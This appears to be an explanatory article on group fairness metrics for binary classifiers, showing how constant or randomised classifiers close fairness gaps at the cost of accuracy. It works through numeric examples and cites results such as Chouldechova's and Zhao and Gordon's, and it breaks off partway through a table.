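# Fairness and accuracy in classifiers: why a less accurate model can look fairer

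## How classifiers are scored for accuracy and for fairness

A binary classifier is a program that gives each case one of two labels. Banks use them to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan, and courts in the United States use them to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Developers have long judged a classifier by how often its labels are right. Since the early 2010s, researchers have also studied whether classifiers treat groups of people alike, such as men and women, or black and white defendants. Accuracy and fairness scores are hard to interpret together because a classifier can treat two groups more alike just by becoming less accurate.

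### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers learn from records of past cases. Each record holds some features of a person, such as income and credit history, and a true label for what actually happened. The classifier learns to turn a new person's features into a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance of a positive label. A threshold turns the score into a decision, with everyone above it getting the positive label and everyone else the negative one.

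The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Classification*, a chapter in the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives one half as the best threshold when both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the score is the true probability. In the chapter's lending example, a bad loan costs six times what a good loan earns, so a bank should lend only when the chance of repayment is above six in seven.

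Comparing a classifier's labels with the actual outcomes gives four counts. In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 loan applicants would repay (the positive label) and 500 would default.

| | Classifier predicts "will repay" | Classifier predicts "will default" |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 380 true positives (TP) | 120 false negatives (FN) |
| Would default | 70 false positives (FP) | 430 true negatives (TN) |

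The usual measures of performance are ratios of these counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right: (380 + 430) / 1,000, or 81%.
- The true positive rate is the share of real positives that the classifier labels positive: 380 / 500, or 76%.
- The false positive rate is the share of real negatives that the classifier labels positive: 70 / 500, or 14%.
- Precision is the share of positive labels that are right: 380 / 450, or 84%.

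Two other rates matter for fairness. The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive (here 50%), and the selection rate is the share that the classifier labels positive (here 45%).

A "positive" label can be good or bad for the person who receives it. A loan applicant benefits from one, but for a defendant it usually means "will reoffend", so a false positive is a defendant whom the court wrongly treats as dangerous.

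Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. To evaluate a classifier's scores without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the area under the curve that these two rates trace as the threshold changes. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

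### When one label is common

When most records share the same label, a classifier can have high accuracy without identifying any of the rest. The Bank dataset, a standard benchmark, holds records of 30,488 clients of a Portuguese bank, and the task is to predict who will take out a term deposit. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that 87.3% of the clients have the majority label, "no". A constant classifier that labels every client "no" is therefore 87.3% accurate but identifies none of the subscribers.

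A useful model can be less accurate than the constant classifier. Out of 1,000 such clients, 127 subscribe. Suppose a model finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 100 of the other 873. Its accuracy is 85.3%, two percentage points below the constant classifier's, but a marketing department would prefer it.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of real negatives that the classifier labels negative), so each label counts equally however rare it is. The constant classifier gets 0% on one rate and 100% on the other, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. The model in the example gets 63% and 89%, for a balanced accuracy of about 76%. Chen and colleagues report balanced accuracy as "macro-recall".

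The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It ranges from −1, where every label is wrong, to 1, where every label is right. A score of 0 is no better than random prediction. The model above scores about 0.45. For a constant classifier, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which software reports as 0 by convention.

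### Measures of fairness between groups

A group fairness measure compares one of these ratios across groups. Suppose the 1,000 loan applicants fall into two groups of 500.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 240 | 140 |
| False negatives | 60 | 60 |
| False positives | 40 | 30 |
| True negatives | 160 | 270 |
| Base rate | 60% | 40% |
| Selection rate | 56% | 34% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 70% |
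| False positive rate | 20% | 10% |
| Error rate | 20% | 18% |
| Precision | 86% | 82% |

In the formulas below, G is a person's group, Y is their true label, and Ŷ is the label the classifier assigns. A label of 1 means positive. P(A | B) is the share of people meeting condition B who also meet condition A.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 2)

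Demographic parity addresses the complaint that one group receives less of what a decision provides. The lender in the example misses parity by 22 percentage points. The formula does not use the true label, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections on that basis. First, a firm could accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other and still satisfy the measure. Second, a perfectly accurate classifier fails it when base rates differ. In the Adult dataset, which holds 1994 US census records and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, 31% of men and 11% of women are labeled high-income, so a perfect classifier would show a gap of 20 points.

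Hardt and colleagues proposed two measures that use the true label. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = 2)

The complaint here is that deserving people in one group get turned away more often. Among applicants who would repay, the lender refuses 20% in group 1 and 30% in group 2. Equalized odds adds the same demand for false positive rates, so that the equation must hold for real negatives as well:

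P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = 2), for y = 0 and y = 1

This matters most where a positive label is a burden, because the false positive rate then measures how often people suffer for something they would not have done. A perfect classifier satisfies both measures.

The error-rate gap is the difference between groups in the share of wrong predictions:

P(Ŷ ≠ Y | G = 1) − P(Ŷ ≠ Y | G = 2)

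This measure addresses the complaint that a tool works less well for some people than for others, which is the natural worry about a face recognition system or a medical test. It does not distinguish between kinds of mistakes. In the example, there is a two-point gap to the disadvantage of group 1, even though that group gets far more of the loans.

Predictive parity requires equal precision:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = 2)

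Without predictive parity (equal precision across groups), a positive label is weaker evidence about members of one group than about members of the other. Calibration is the corresponding requirement for scores. Among people with a score of 0.7, for example, the share of real positives should be the same in each group.

The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The COMPAS dataset covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, and records whether each reoffended within two years. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings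 belong together. For any classifier with base rate p,

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × true positive rate

In the data, the base rate is 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision is 60% and the true positive rate is 65% in both groups, the formula gives false positive rates of 45% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants. When base rates differ, an imperfect tool that satisfies predictive parity cannot also satisfy equalized odds. ProPublica and Northpointe could therefore both be right about the numbers and still disagree about which fairness criterion should count.

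Few classifiers meet any of these conditions exactly, so researchers report the size of the violation. The online tutorial *Group Fairness Metrics* uses an invented hiring dataset in which the model selects 23% of men, 15% of women and 11% of non-binary applicants. The demographic parity gap, measured as the difference between the highest and lowest rates, is 12 percentage points. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is 0.48, well below the 0.8 that some authors take from the "80 percent rule" in American discussions of employment discrimination. A reader cannot tell from either figure alone which groups differ or how high the rates are.

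Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group for which it does worst, which is 80% in the lending example. It rises only if that group gets better predictions.

### Where the measures come from

Two papers shaped how computer scientists use these measures. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) formally defined statistical parity and argued that it is not enough. In one of their examples, a firm satisfies parity by deliberately picking unqualified members of a minority, then cites their poor performance to justify discrimination. They proposed treating similar individuals similarly, using a publicly agreed measure of how alike two people are for the task at hand. Such a measure is difficult to specify, and most later work has compared groups instead. The second paper, by Hardt and colleagues, gave equal opportunity and equalized odds their present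 names.

After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers in educational and employment testing tried to define a fair test. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces nearly every current fairness measure to that period. Darlington wrote down a version of demographic parity in 1971. Cole proposed equal true positive rates in 1973, and Linn introduced equal precision that year without advocating it. Petersen and Novick considered what is now called equalized odds in 1976. Work on such definitions largely stopped soon afterwards because the criteria conflicted and nobody could establish which should take priority.

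### Methods that try to close a gap

A bias mitigation method changes the training data, the training procedure or the outputs to try to shrink a gap between groups. Researchers sort these methods by the stage at which they act.

Pre-processing changes the data before training. Reweighting, for example, gives each combination of group and label its own weight. In-processing changes how the model is trained. Adversarial debiasing trains a classifier to be accurate while making a person's group as hard as possible to infer from its predictions. Post-processing changes only the trained model's outputs. It may set a separate threshold for each group or, in the method of Hardt and colleagues, change some predicted labels at random with probabilities chosen to equalize the odds. Post-processing suits an organisation that has bought a model and cannot retrain it, though it usually means explicitly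 applying a different rule to each group.

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 341 publications on bias mitigation methods for tabular data. Of these, 123 used pre-processing, 212 used in-processing and 56 used post-processing, with some papers counted more than once. The most popular fairness measure was the difference in selection rates, which ignores the true label. It was used in 136 papers, compared with 91 for equal opportunity and 51 for equalized odds. The evidence also comes from few datasets. Of the 324 papers with experiments, 77% used Adult and 51% used COMPAS. Image research has its own standard datasets, chiefly CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces with labels for attributes such as wavy hair.

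Nearly all of this work reports success as a smaller gap between groups. Except for worst-group accuracy, none of the fairness measures above accounts for how well the classifier does overall. Hardt and colleagues note that a constant classifier satisfies equalized odds. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) makes the same point about demographic parity and warns of a "race to the bottom", in which groups become equal because the model serves all of them worse. If the lender in the example discarded its model and approved every application, both groups would have a selection rate, a true positive rate and a false positive rate of 100%. Demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds would all hold exactly, but accuracy would fall from 81% to 50%.

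## Why guessing passes most parity tests

If a classifier's labels are unrelated to the people who receive them, its selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates are equal across groups. The lender that approves every application is one example. When a developer replaces some of a model's decisions with random guesses, the gaps between groups in these rates shrink in proportion to the share replaced.

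### Guessing for everyone

Take a classifier that labels each person positive with the same probability c, whatever their features, group or true label. With c = 1/2 it is a fair coin. With c = 0 it is the constant classifier that always answers no, and with c = 1 it always answers yes. For either true label y and either group g,

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = g) = c

Setting y = 1 gives the true positive rate. It is c in both groups, so equal opportunity holds. Setting y = 0 gives the false positive rate, which is also c in both groups, so equalized odds holds as well. A group's selection rate combines these two rates (TPR and FPR for short) in proportions that depend on its base rate p:

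selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = p × c + (1 − p) × c = c

A classifier that guesses by flipping a coin gives everyone the same chance of being selected, whatever their group or true label. The gaps between groups in true positive rate, false positive rate and selection rate are therefore exactly zero. It satisfies demographic parity even when the groups have different base rates. It also meets the alternative criterion that Dwork and colleagues proposed, which is to treat similar individuals similarly.

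A developer can therefore close a gap in true or false positive rates without moving any errors from one group to another, as Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues point out in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022).

When base rates differ, guessing is also the only way to satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds together. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give a short proof. Suppose equalized odds holds, so that both groups share one true positive rate and one false positive rate. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's leaves

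selection gap = (p₁ − p₂) × (TPR − FPR)

Under equalized odds, the gap between two groups' selection rates is zero only if their base rates are equal or the classifier's true and false positive rates are equal. In the second case, the classifier is as likely to select a real negative as a real positive. Their example is a bank that screens 8,000 mortgage applicants from two age groups. In one group 33% would repay on time, and in the other 10% would. A classifier that passes 30% of the good applicants and 30% of the bad ones in each group satisfies both equalized odds and equal selection rates. A better classifier, which passes 70% of the good and 30% of the bad, still satisfies equalized odds but selects 43% of the first group and 34% of the second. Requiring both conditions here would rule out every informative classifier, including a perfect one.

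On some data, requiring equal opportunity alone also makes a constant classifier the most accurate one allowed. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2021) constructs such cases. In one of them, people fall into four cells, defined by their group and one yes-or-no feature. Real positives make up 45% of one cell and between 75% and 80% of each of the other three. Without the fairness requirement, the most accurate classifier rejects only the 45% cell and is right 68.75% of the time. Approving everyone is right 65% of the time, and no classifier with equal true positive rates does better. This can happen only when the features leave the true label uncertain, since a perfect classifier always has equal true positive rates.

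In *Proxy Fairness*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) summarise many experiments at Google on training classifiers to meet fairness goals. In the worst cases, only degenerate classifiers, such as a random one, met the goal. Gupta and colleagues found equalized odds impractical for more than two groups because it often requires deliberate randomness. Equal accuracy was also difficult because accuracy for the other groups fell towards that of the hardest group to classify. In the best cases, a fairness constraint slightly improved accuracy on new data.

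### Guessing for some people

Few developers would deploy a coin. A partly randomised model is harder to recognise. Suppose a developer picks a random share m of people, discards the model's labels for them, and guesses "positive" with probability c instead. For any set of people picked out by group and true label, such as the real positives in group 1, the share with a positive label becomes

new rate = (1 − m) × old rate + m × c

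The last term is the same in both groups, so it drops out of the difference between them:

new gap = (1 − m) × old gap

This holds for true positive rates, for false positive rates and, by the same argument, for selection rates. Accuracy moves along a straight line towards the accuracy of the guess:

new accuracy = (1 − m) × old accuracy + m × accuracy of the guess

A classifier that guesses by flipping a fair coin is right half the time whatever the base rates are, while one that always predicts the same label is right as often as that label is true.

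In this example, a model classifies two groups of 1,000 people each. Group 1 has 500 real positives. The model finds 400 of them and wrongly labels 100 of the 500 negatives as positive. Group 2 has 300 real positives. The model finds 180 of them and wrongly labels 70 of the 700 negatives as positive. The table shows the results as fair coin flips replace more of the model's decisions, with a classifier that labels everyone negative for comparison. Where a cell has two figures, group 1 comes first.

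| | Original model | Coin for 50% | Coin for 60% | Coin for everyone | Always no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 65.25% | 62.2% | 50% | 60% |
| Selection rates | 50%, 25% | 50%, 37.5% | 50%, 40% | 50%, 50% | 0%, 0% |
| Selection gap (points) | 25 | 12.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Selection ratio | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.00 | undefined |
| True positive rates | 80%, 60% | 65%, 55% | 62%, 54% | 50%, 50% | 0%, 0% |
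| False positive rates | 20%, 10% | 35%, 30% | 38%, 34% | 50%, 50% | 0%, 0% |
| Error rates | 20%, 19% | 35%, 34.5% | 38%, 37.6% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 30% |
| Precision | 80%, 72% | 65%, 44% | 62%, 40.5% | 50%, 30% | undefined |

Randomising half the decisions halves the gaps between the groups in selection, true positive and false positive rates. It adds no information about group 2, and the actual positives in that group are less likely to be correctly identified than before.

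The selection ratio matters because of the 80 percent rule, also called the four-fifths rule. *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms* (2020) traces the rule to the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. A ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence of adverse impact, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). Auditors of deployed systems use the same threshold. The original model's ratio is 0.50, and randomising 60% of its decisions raises it to exactly 0.80.

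Group 2 then receives 400 positive labels instead of 250. Of these, 162 go to real positives, down from 180, and 238 go to real negatives, up from 70. If the labels are loans, the group gets 150 more loans, but it also has 168 more defaults, and 18 fewer loans go to people who would repay. Group 1 still gets 500 loans, but 90 of them move from people who would repay to people who would not.

If the developer replaces randomly chosen decisions with a yes instead of a coin flip, replacing 43% of them is enough to raise the ratio of selection rates to 0.80, and accuracy stays slightly higher, at 63.1%. Replacing decisions with a no never raises the ratio, because it multiplies both selection rates by the same factor. When half the decisions are turned into refusals, the rates are 25% and 12.5%, so the gap has halved but the ratio is still 0.50.

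Always answering no loses little accuracy when positives are rare. In the Bank dataset, a constant "no" is 87.3% accurate, so replacing a 90% accurate model with it would close all the gaps in selection, true positive and false positive rates while lowering accuracy by only 2.7 points. Replacing the useful marketing model described earlier, which was 85.3% accurate, would close the gaps and raise accuracy. Reporting plain accuracy beside the gap doesn't protect against this, but balanced accuracy would help because it falls to 50% for any guess.

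A developer can produce a similar effect without randomness by moving the threshold. Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, trained a logistic regression (a standard statistical model) on the Adult data and varied its threshold from 0 to 1. The difference between the shares of men and women labelled high-income fell to zero at both ends, where the model gave that label to everyone or no one, although its scores had not changed. Even at ordinary thresholds, the models in the study labelled fewer people high-income than were recorded as high-income in the data, which made their gaps look smaller.

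Chen and colleagues observe that when researchers report fairness and performance separately, it is hard to judge whether a fairness gain is simply the result of lost performance. A benchmark called Fairea uses the straight-line relationship to check this.

### Measures that guessing does not satisfy

The error-rate gap depends on which guess the developer chooses. A guess is wrong about a real positive with probability 1 − c and about a real negative with probability c. A group's error rate is therefore p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × c, and the difference between groups is

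error-rate gap = (p₁ − p₂) × (1 − 2c)

For an always-no classifier, c is 0 and the error-rate gap equals the difference in base rates. In the example, the gap rises from 1 point to 20, because "no" is wrong for 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 2. A fair coin makes the second factor zero, so both groups have the same error rate. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) shows more generally that when a classifier satisfies equalized odds and base rates differ, its accuracy is equal across groups only if its false negative rate equals its false positive rate.

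Guessing fails predictive parity when the groups' base rates differ. A coin flip is unrelated to the truth, so the people it labels positive are a random sample of their group, and precision equals the group's base rate. In the example, precision falls to 50% and 30% when every decision is random, and the gap grows from 8 points to 20. The gap is even larger, at 21.5 points, when only 60% of decisions are randomised.

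Replacing labels with "no" affects precision differently. It removes positive labels at random, so those that remain are as reliable as before, and the gap stays at 8 points until no positive labels are left. Precision is then zero divided by zero, and *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes that predictive parity cannot be stated. A program that prints 0 for undefined precision would report a gap of 0, which a careless reader would take as a pass.

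*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) lists another group measure, equal area under the curve in each group. Guessing satisfies it because an uninformative score has an area of 0.5 in every group. The table below lists all these measures. The figures in points are for the example, where base rates differ by 20 points.

| Measure | Constant classifier | Coin-flip classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity (gap) | Satisfied exactly | Satisfied exactly |
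| Selection ratio | 1 for always yes, undefined for always no | 1 |
| Equal opportunity | Satisfied exactly | Satisfied exactly |
| Equalized odds | Satisfied exactly | Satisfied exactly |
| Equal area under the curve | Satisfied exactly, at 0.5 | Satisfied exactly, at 0.5 |
| Equal error rates | Fails by 20 points | Satisfied by a fair coin, fails with any other |
| Predictive parity | Undefined for always no, fails by 20 points for always yes | Fails by 20 points |
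| Calibration in each group | Fails by 20 points for any single score | Fails by 20 points |
| Worst-group accuracy (80% originally) | 50% for always no, 30% for always yes | 50% for a fair coin |

Guessing fails predictive parity and calibration only because the groups' base rates differ. If both groups had a base rate of 40%, a guess would produce the same mix of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives in each. The comparisons in the table all depend on these shares, so guessing would pass every one that remains defined.

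Worst-group accuracy would still reveal guessing, but some other measures of the worst-off group would not. Zietlow and colleagues note that a classifier maximizes the lowest true positive rate of any group by always answering yes.

### Guessing with scores

Calibration applies to scores, and some uninformative scores pass it while others fail. Giving everyone in the example a score of 0.40, the overall base rate, is right on average but too low for group 1 and too high for group 2. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) points out that the only constant score that is calibrated for a group is that group's base rate. A developer could therefore give everyone in group 1 a score of 0.50 and everyone in group 2 a score of 0.30. The scores would be perfectly calibrated for both groups, even though they don't distinguish between people in the same group.

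That trick has a cost elsewhere. Real positives in group 1 now score 20 points higher than real positives in group 2, and the same is true of real negatives. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that the two kinds of unfairness add up to a fixed total:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × [P(G = 1 | Y = 1) − P(G = 1 | Y = 0)]

Imbalance, the counterpart of the equalized-odds gap for scores, is the gap in average scores between groups among people with the same true label. Miscalibration is the gap in actual outcomes between groups among people with the same score. The formula weights each gap by the number of people it concerns and by how evenly they are split between the two groups. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the true label, which is 0 or 1. The bracket is group 1's share of real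 positives minus its share of real negatives, which no model can change. In the example it is 0.625 − 0.417, or 0.208.

The identity requires scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. Converting the original model's labels to such scores gives 0.77 for a positive label and 0.18 for a negative one. The totals are then:

| Score | Mean squared error | Imbalance | Miscalibration | Total |
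|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, 0.77 or 0.18 | 0.156 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| 0.40 for everyone | 0.240 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Each group's base rate, 0.50 or 0.30 | 0.230 | 0.048 | 0 | 0.048 |

Each uninformative score removes one kind of unfairness but increases the other by a larger amount. Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness go together when fairness is measured by this total. They acknowledge that a small total does not guarantee that each part is small, because its terms can be positive or negative, so an unfairness against one group can cancel an unfairness against the other.

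### Guessing in one group only

A developer who can see group membership does not need to randomise everyone. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) notes that assigning random labels in one group is enough for demographic parity if the selection rates match. In the example, the original model selects half of group 1. Flipping a fair coin for group 2 alone selects half of that group too, so demographic parity holds exactly. Accuracy is then 80% for group 1 and 50% for group 2, and the gap in true positive rates widens from 20 points to 30.

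A developer can also satisfy equal opportunity by making the classifier worse for the better-off group. If a random quarter of group 1's predictions are changed to "no", that group's true positive rate falls from 80% to 60% and matches group 2's. Overall accuracy is still 76.75%, much higher than if a coin flip decided everyone's result, but nothing has changed for anyone in group 2. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) objects that the worse-off group is indifferent between the old classifier and the new one, while the other group strongly prefers the old one.

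Some established methods work partly by changing labels at random. The post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues chooses these changes so that both groups have the same true positive and false positive rates, at the highest possible accuracy. In the example, those rates are 62.5% and 15.6%. The method turns 22% of group 1's labels into "no" at random, and 6% of group 2's into "yes". Equalized odds then holds exactly at 75.6% accuracy, against 60% for the best constant classifier. The true positive rate rises by 2.5 points in group 2 and falls by 17.5 in group 1, so the gap closes mostly through levelling down. Even so, the method loses far less accuracy than indiscriminate guessing. Since both produce zero gaps, the gaps alone are little guide to how well a developer achieved them.

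Pleiss and colleagues studied a version that preserves calibration. It replaces a random share of the better-served group's scores with that group's base rate, which raises the group's error rate in proportion to the share replaced, until it matches the other group's. They prove that no calibrated classifier can do better without a better model for the worse-served group. They still found the method unsatisfactory, because it harms one group without helping the other and because the members who bear the harm are chosen at random. The method could not work on the COMPAS data, because matching the false positive rate for black defendants would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than giving all of them their base rate.

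### Correcting the gap for lost information

Since randomisation shrinks a gap by a known factor, a suitable ratio can cancel it. Guessing adds the same amount, m × c, to the overall true positive rate and to the overall false positive rate. The difference between those two rates therefore shrinks by the factor 1 − m, just as the gaps do, and

gap / (TPR − FPR)

stays the same. The original model's overall rates are 72.5% and 14.2%, a difference of 58.3 points. Its selection gap is 25 points, so the ratio is 0.43. With half the decisions randomised, the figures are 12.5 and 29.2 points, and the ratio is still 0.43. The corresponding ratio for true positive rates stays at 0.34. With a coin for everyone, both parts are zero and the ratio is undefined, which at least cannot pass for a good result.

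The correction works only when the developer randomises both groups equally. If the developer instead refuses a random quarter of group 1, the gap in true positive rates falls to zero, so the ratio is also zero and the model would count as perfectly fair.

Žliobaitė proposed a different correction, for models that select different numbers of people. It divides the selection gap by the largest gap possible at the model's overall selection rate, which would occur if every member of the favoured group were selected before anyone else. On the Adult data, a logistic regression had a raw gap of 18.3 points, slightly below the 19.9 points in the data. The corrected figures were 61% for the model and 54% for the data, so the model had widened the difference. In the two-group example, the correction removes the effect of extra refusals but not of coin flips. The corrected gap is 33% for the original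 model, still 33% after half its decisions become "no", and 14% after coin flips replace half of them.

### Guessing in small samples

The results so far describe long-run rates. In a finite test set, a fair coin comes up heads more often in one group than in the other by chance. The average gap in selection rates is about 1.8 percentage points with two groups of 1,000, and about 8 points with two groups of 50. True positive rates vary more because they are calculated only from the real positives. If the groups of 50 have the base rates in the example, they contain 25 and 15 real positives, and the average gap in true positive rates is about 13 points.

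More groups make the problem worse. If a fair coin labels 100 groups of 50 people each, the highest and lowest selection rates typically differ by about 35 percentage points. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) prove that several common measures of the differences between groups are too large on average in finite samples, and their simulations gave the same result for the other measures they tested. In one simulation, a model was equally accurate for all 100 groups, so the true variation was zero. The usual 95% uncertainty intervals excluded zero in all 1,000 runs. After a correction that subtracts the expected sampling noise, the intervals included zero in more than 99% of runs.

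In Adult, a real dataset, true positive rates seemed to differ significantly between racial groups and between age groups, but after the same correction for noise, Lum and colleagues could no longer rule out zero variation. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a similar distortion, where the usual measures of calibration error are higher for smaller groups even when the scores are equally well calibrated.

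A classifier that gives everyone the same label always has a gap of exactly zero between groups in selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate, however small the test set. If it guesses by coin flip instead, noise almost always produces some gap in a small test set. When all three gaps are exactly zero in a small test, the first thing to check is how many people the classifier gave each label.

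## When equal treatment of groups must cost accuracy

Replacing decisions with coin flips loses accuracy that a better method could keep, but some fairness requirements limit accuracy however well a developer builds the model. When base rates differ between groups, no classifier that satisfies demographic parity can be perfectly accurate. A perfect classifier does satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds, but these requirements can still lower the best achievable accuracy when the available features leave the true label uncertain. All these results measure accuracy against recorded labels, which may be wrong.

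### The minimum cost of demographic parity

A perfect classifier selects exactly the real positives, so each group's selection rate equals its base rate. Any difference between the two rates must come from errors. Suppose a group has base rate p and selection rate s. Each false positive adds one person to those selected, and each false negative removes one, so

s − p = (false positives − false negatives) / group size

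The group's error rate is the sum of the same two counts, divided by the group's size. A sum of two counts is never smaller than their difference, so

error rate ≥ |s − p|

Under demographic parity, both groups have the same s. Adding their error rates gives

error rate₁ + error rate₂ ≥ |s − p₁| + |s − p₂| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|

The last step holds because the distance from p₁ to p₂ through s is at least the direct distance. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves this bound for every algorithm and every choice of features.

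In the running example, the base rates are 50% and 30%, so the two groups' error rates under demographic parity must add up to at least 20 percentage points. At least one group therefore has an error rate of 10% or more. Because the groups are the same size, the overall error rate is the average of the two, which is at least 10%, so a classifier that satisfies demographic parity can be at most 90% accurate.

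A developer who knew every true label could reach 90% in several ways:

| Selection rate in both groups | Errors in group 1 | Errors in group 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 20%, all false positives | 90% |
| 40% | 10%, all false negatives | 10%, all false positives | 90% |
| 30% | 20%, all false negatives | None | 90% |

Suppose the classifier decides who gets a loan. In the first row, the lender makes another 200 loans to group 2 that will default. In the last row, the lender refuses 200 applicants in group 1 who would have repaid and changes nothing for group 2, which is levelling down. Accuracy and the parity gap are identical in all three rows, so neither figure helps a lender choose between them.

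The highest possible overall accuracy depends on the sizes of the groups. If group 2 were only a tenth of the population, a classifier could select 50% of each group and be 98% accurate overall, with all its errors in group 2. Zhao and Gordon warn that overall error can stay small in this way even when the error rate for a minority is large.

Approximate parity sacrifices less accuracy. If the selection rates may differ by d, then by the same argument the two groups' error rates must add up to at least |p₁ − p₂| − d. In the example, the four-fifths rule would allow selection rates of 50% and 40%, which raises the maximum accuracy from 90% to 95%.

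Real models usually make far more errors than the bound requires. The original model in the example has error rates of 20% and 19%, which already add up to 39 points, so the bound alone does not show that parity would reduce its accuracy. Parity would reduce it, though, because the model has no information about which of its labels are wrong. Using only those labels and group membership, the way to reach parity that loses the least accuracy is to refuse a random half of the people selected in group 1. Both selection rates are then 25%, and accuracy falls from 80.5% to 73%.

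### The cost of equalized odds

Equalized odds requires no loss of accuracy when the features determine the true label, whatever the base rates are. It can require a loss when the features predict the label better in one group than in the other. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, call this a difference in separability and measure it with Chernoff information, which is larger when the features of real positives and real negatives overlap less. They prove that when Chernoff information differs between groups, adjusting the best classifier to meet a group fairness criterion worsens their measure of accuracy for at least one group.

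Equal opportunity can sometimes be achieved with only a small loss of accuracy. Suppose two groups are the same size, half the members of each are real positives, and the scores of positives and negatives follow bell curves with the same spread. The average positive scores three standard deviations above the average negative in group 1 (Chernoff information 1.125), and two above in group 2 (0.5). With the most accurate threshold for each group, the error rates are 6.7% and 15.9%, and the true positive rates are 93% and 84%. Raising the threshold in group 1 and lowering it in group 2 can bring both true positive rates to 89%. This satisfies equal opportunity and reduces overall accuracy only from 88.7% to 88.1%.

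### Demographic parity and equalized odds together

When base rates differ, only guessing satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, as the formula for the selection gap has already shown. Bargh and colleagues add a geometric proof that starts from demographic parity. If both groups have selection rate q, a group with base rate p must satisfy

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = q

On a graph of true positive rate against false positive rate, this equation is a straight line with slope −(1 − p)/p. Groups with different base rates have lines with different slopes, which cross only once. Setting both rates to q solves the equation for any p, so the lines cross at TPR = FPR = q. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so both must be at this crossing, where the classifier's predictions are no better than random guesses.

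Bargh and colleagues credit a 2020 comparison of fairness metrics with an earlier version of this result. They add the picture and its practical consequences. In their mortgage example, 33% of the first group and 10% of the second are good applicants. The bank can select 30% of each group and also find 70% of the good applicants in each. But it then selects 10% of the bad applicants in the first group and 26% in the second, a difference that an auditor comparing only selection rates would miss.

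Auditors often have only selection rates, because nobody knows the true labels of the people they are checking. Bargh and colleagues point out that Dutch guidance on risk profiling recommends comparing selection rates between groups and does not explicitly mention false positive or false negative rates. They advise auditors to look for differences in base rates before relying on this comparison.

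### When equal opportunity leaves only a trivial classifier

Equal opportunity alone can sometimes cost everything a model has learned, as in the four-cell example from Pinzón and colleagues, where no classifier with equal true positive rates beats approving everyone. Scaling that example to 800 people shows why:

| | Chance of being a real positive | People | Real positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, feature absent | 45% | 300 | 135 |
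| Group A, feature present | 75% | 100 | 75 |
| Group B, feature absent | 75% | 200 | 150 |
| Group B, feature present | 80% | 200 | 160 |

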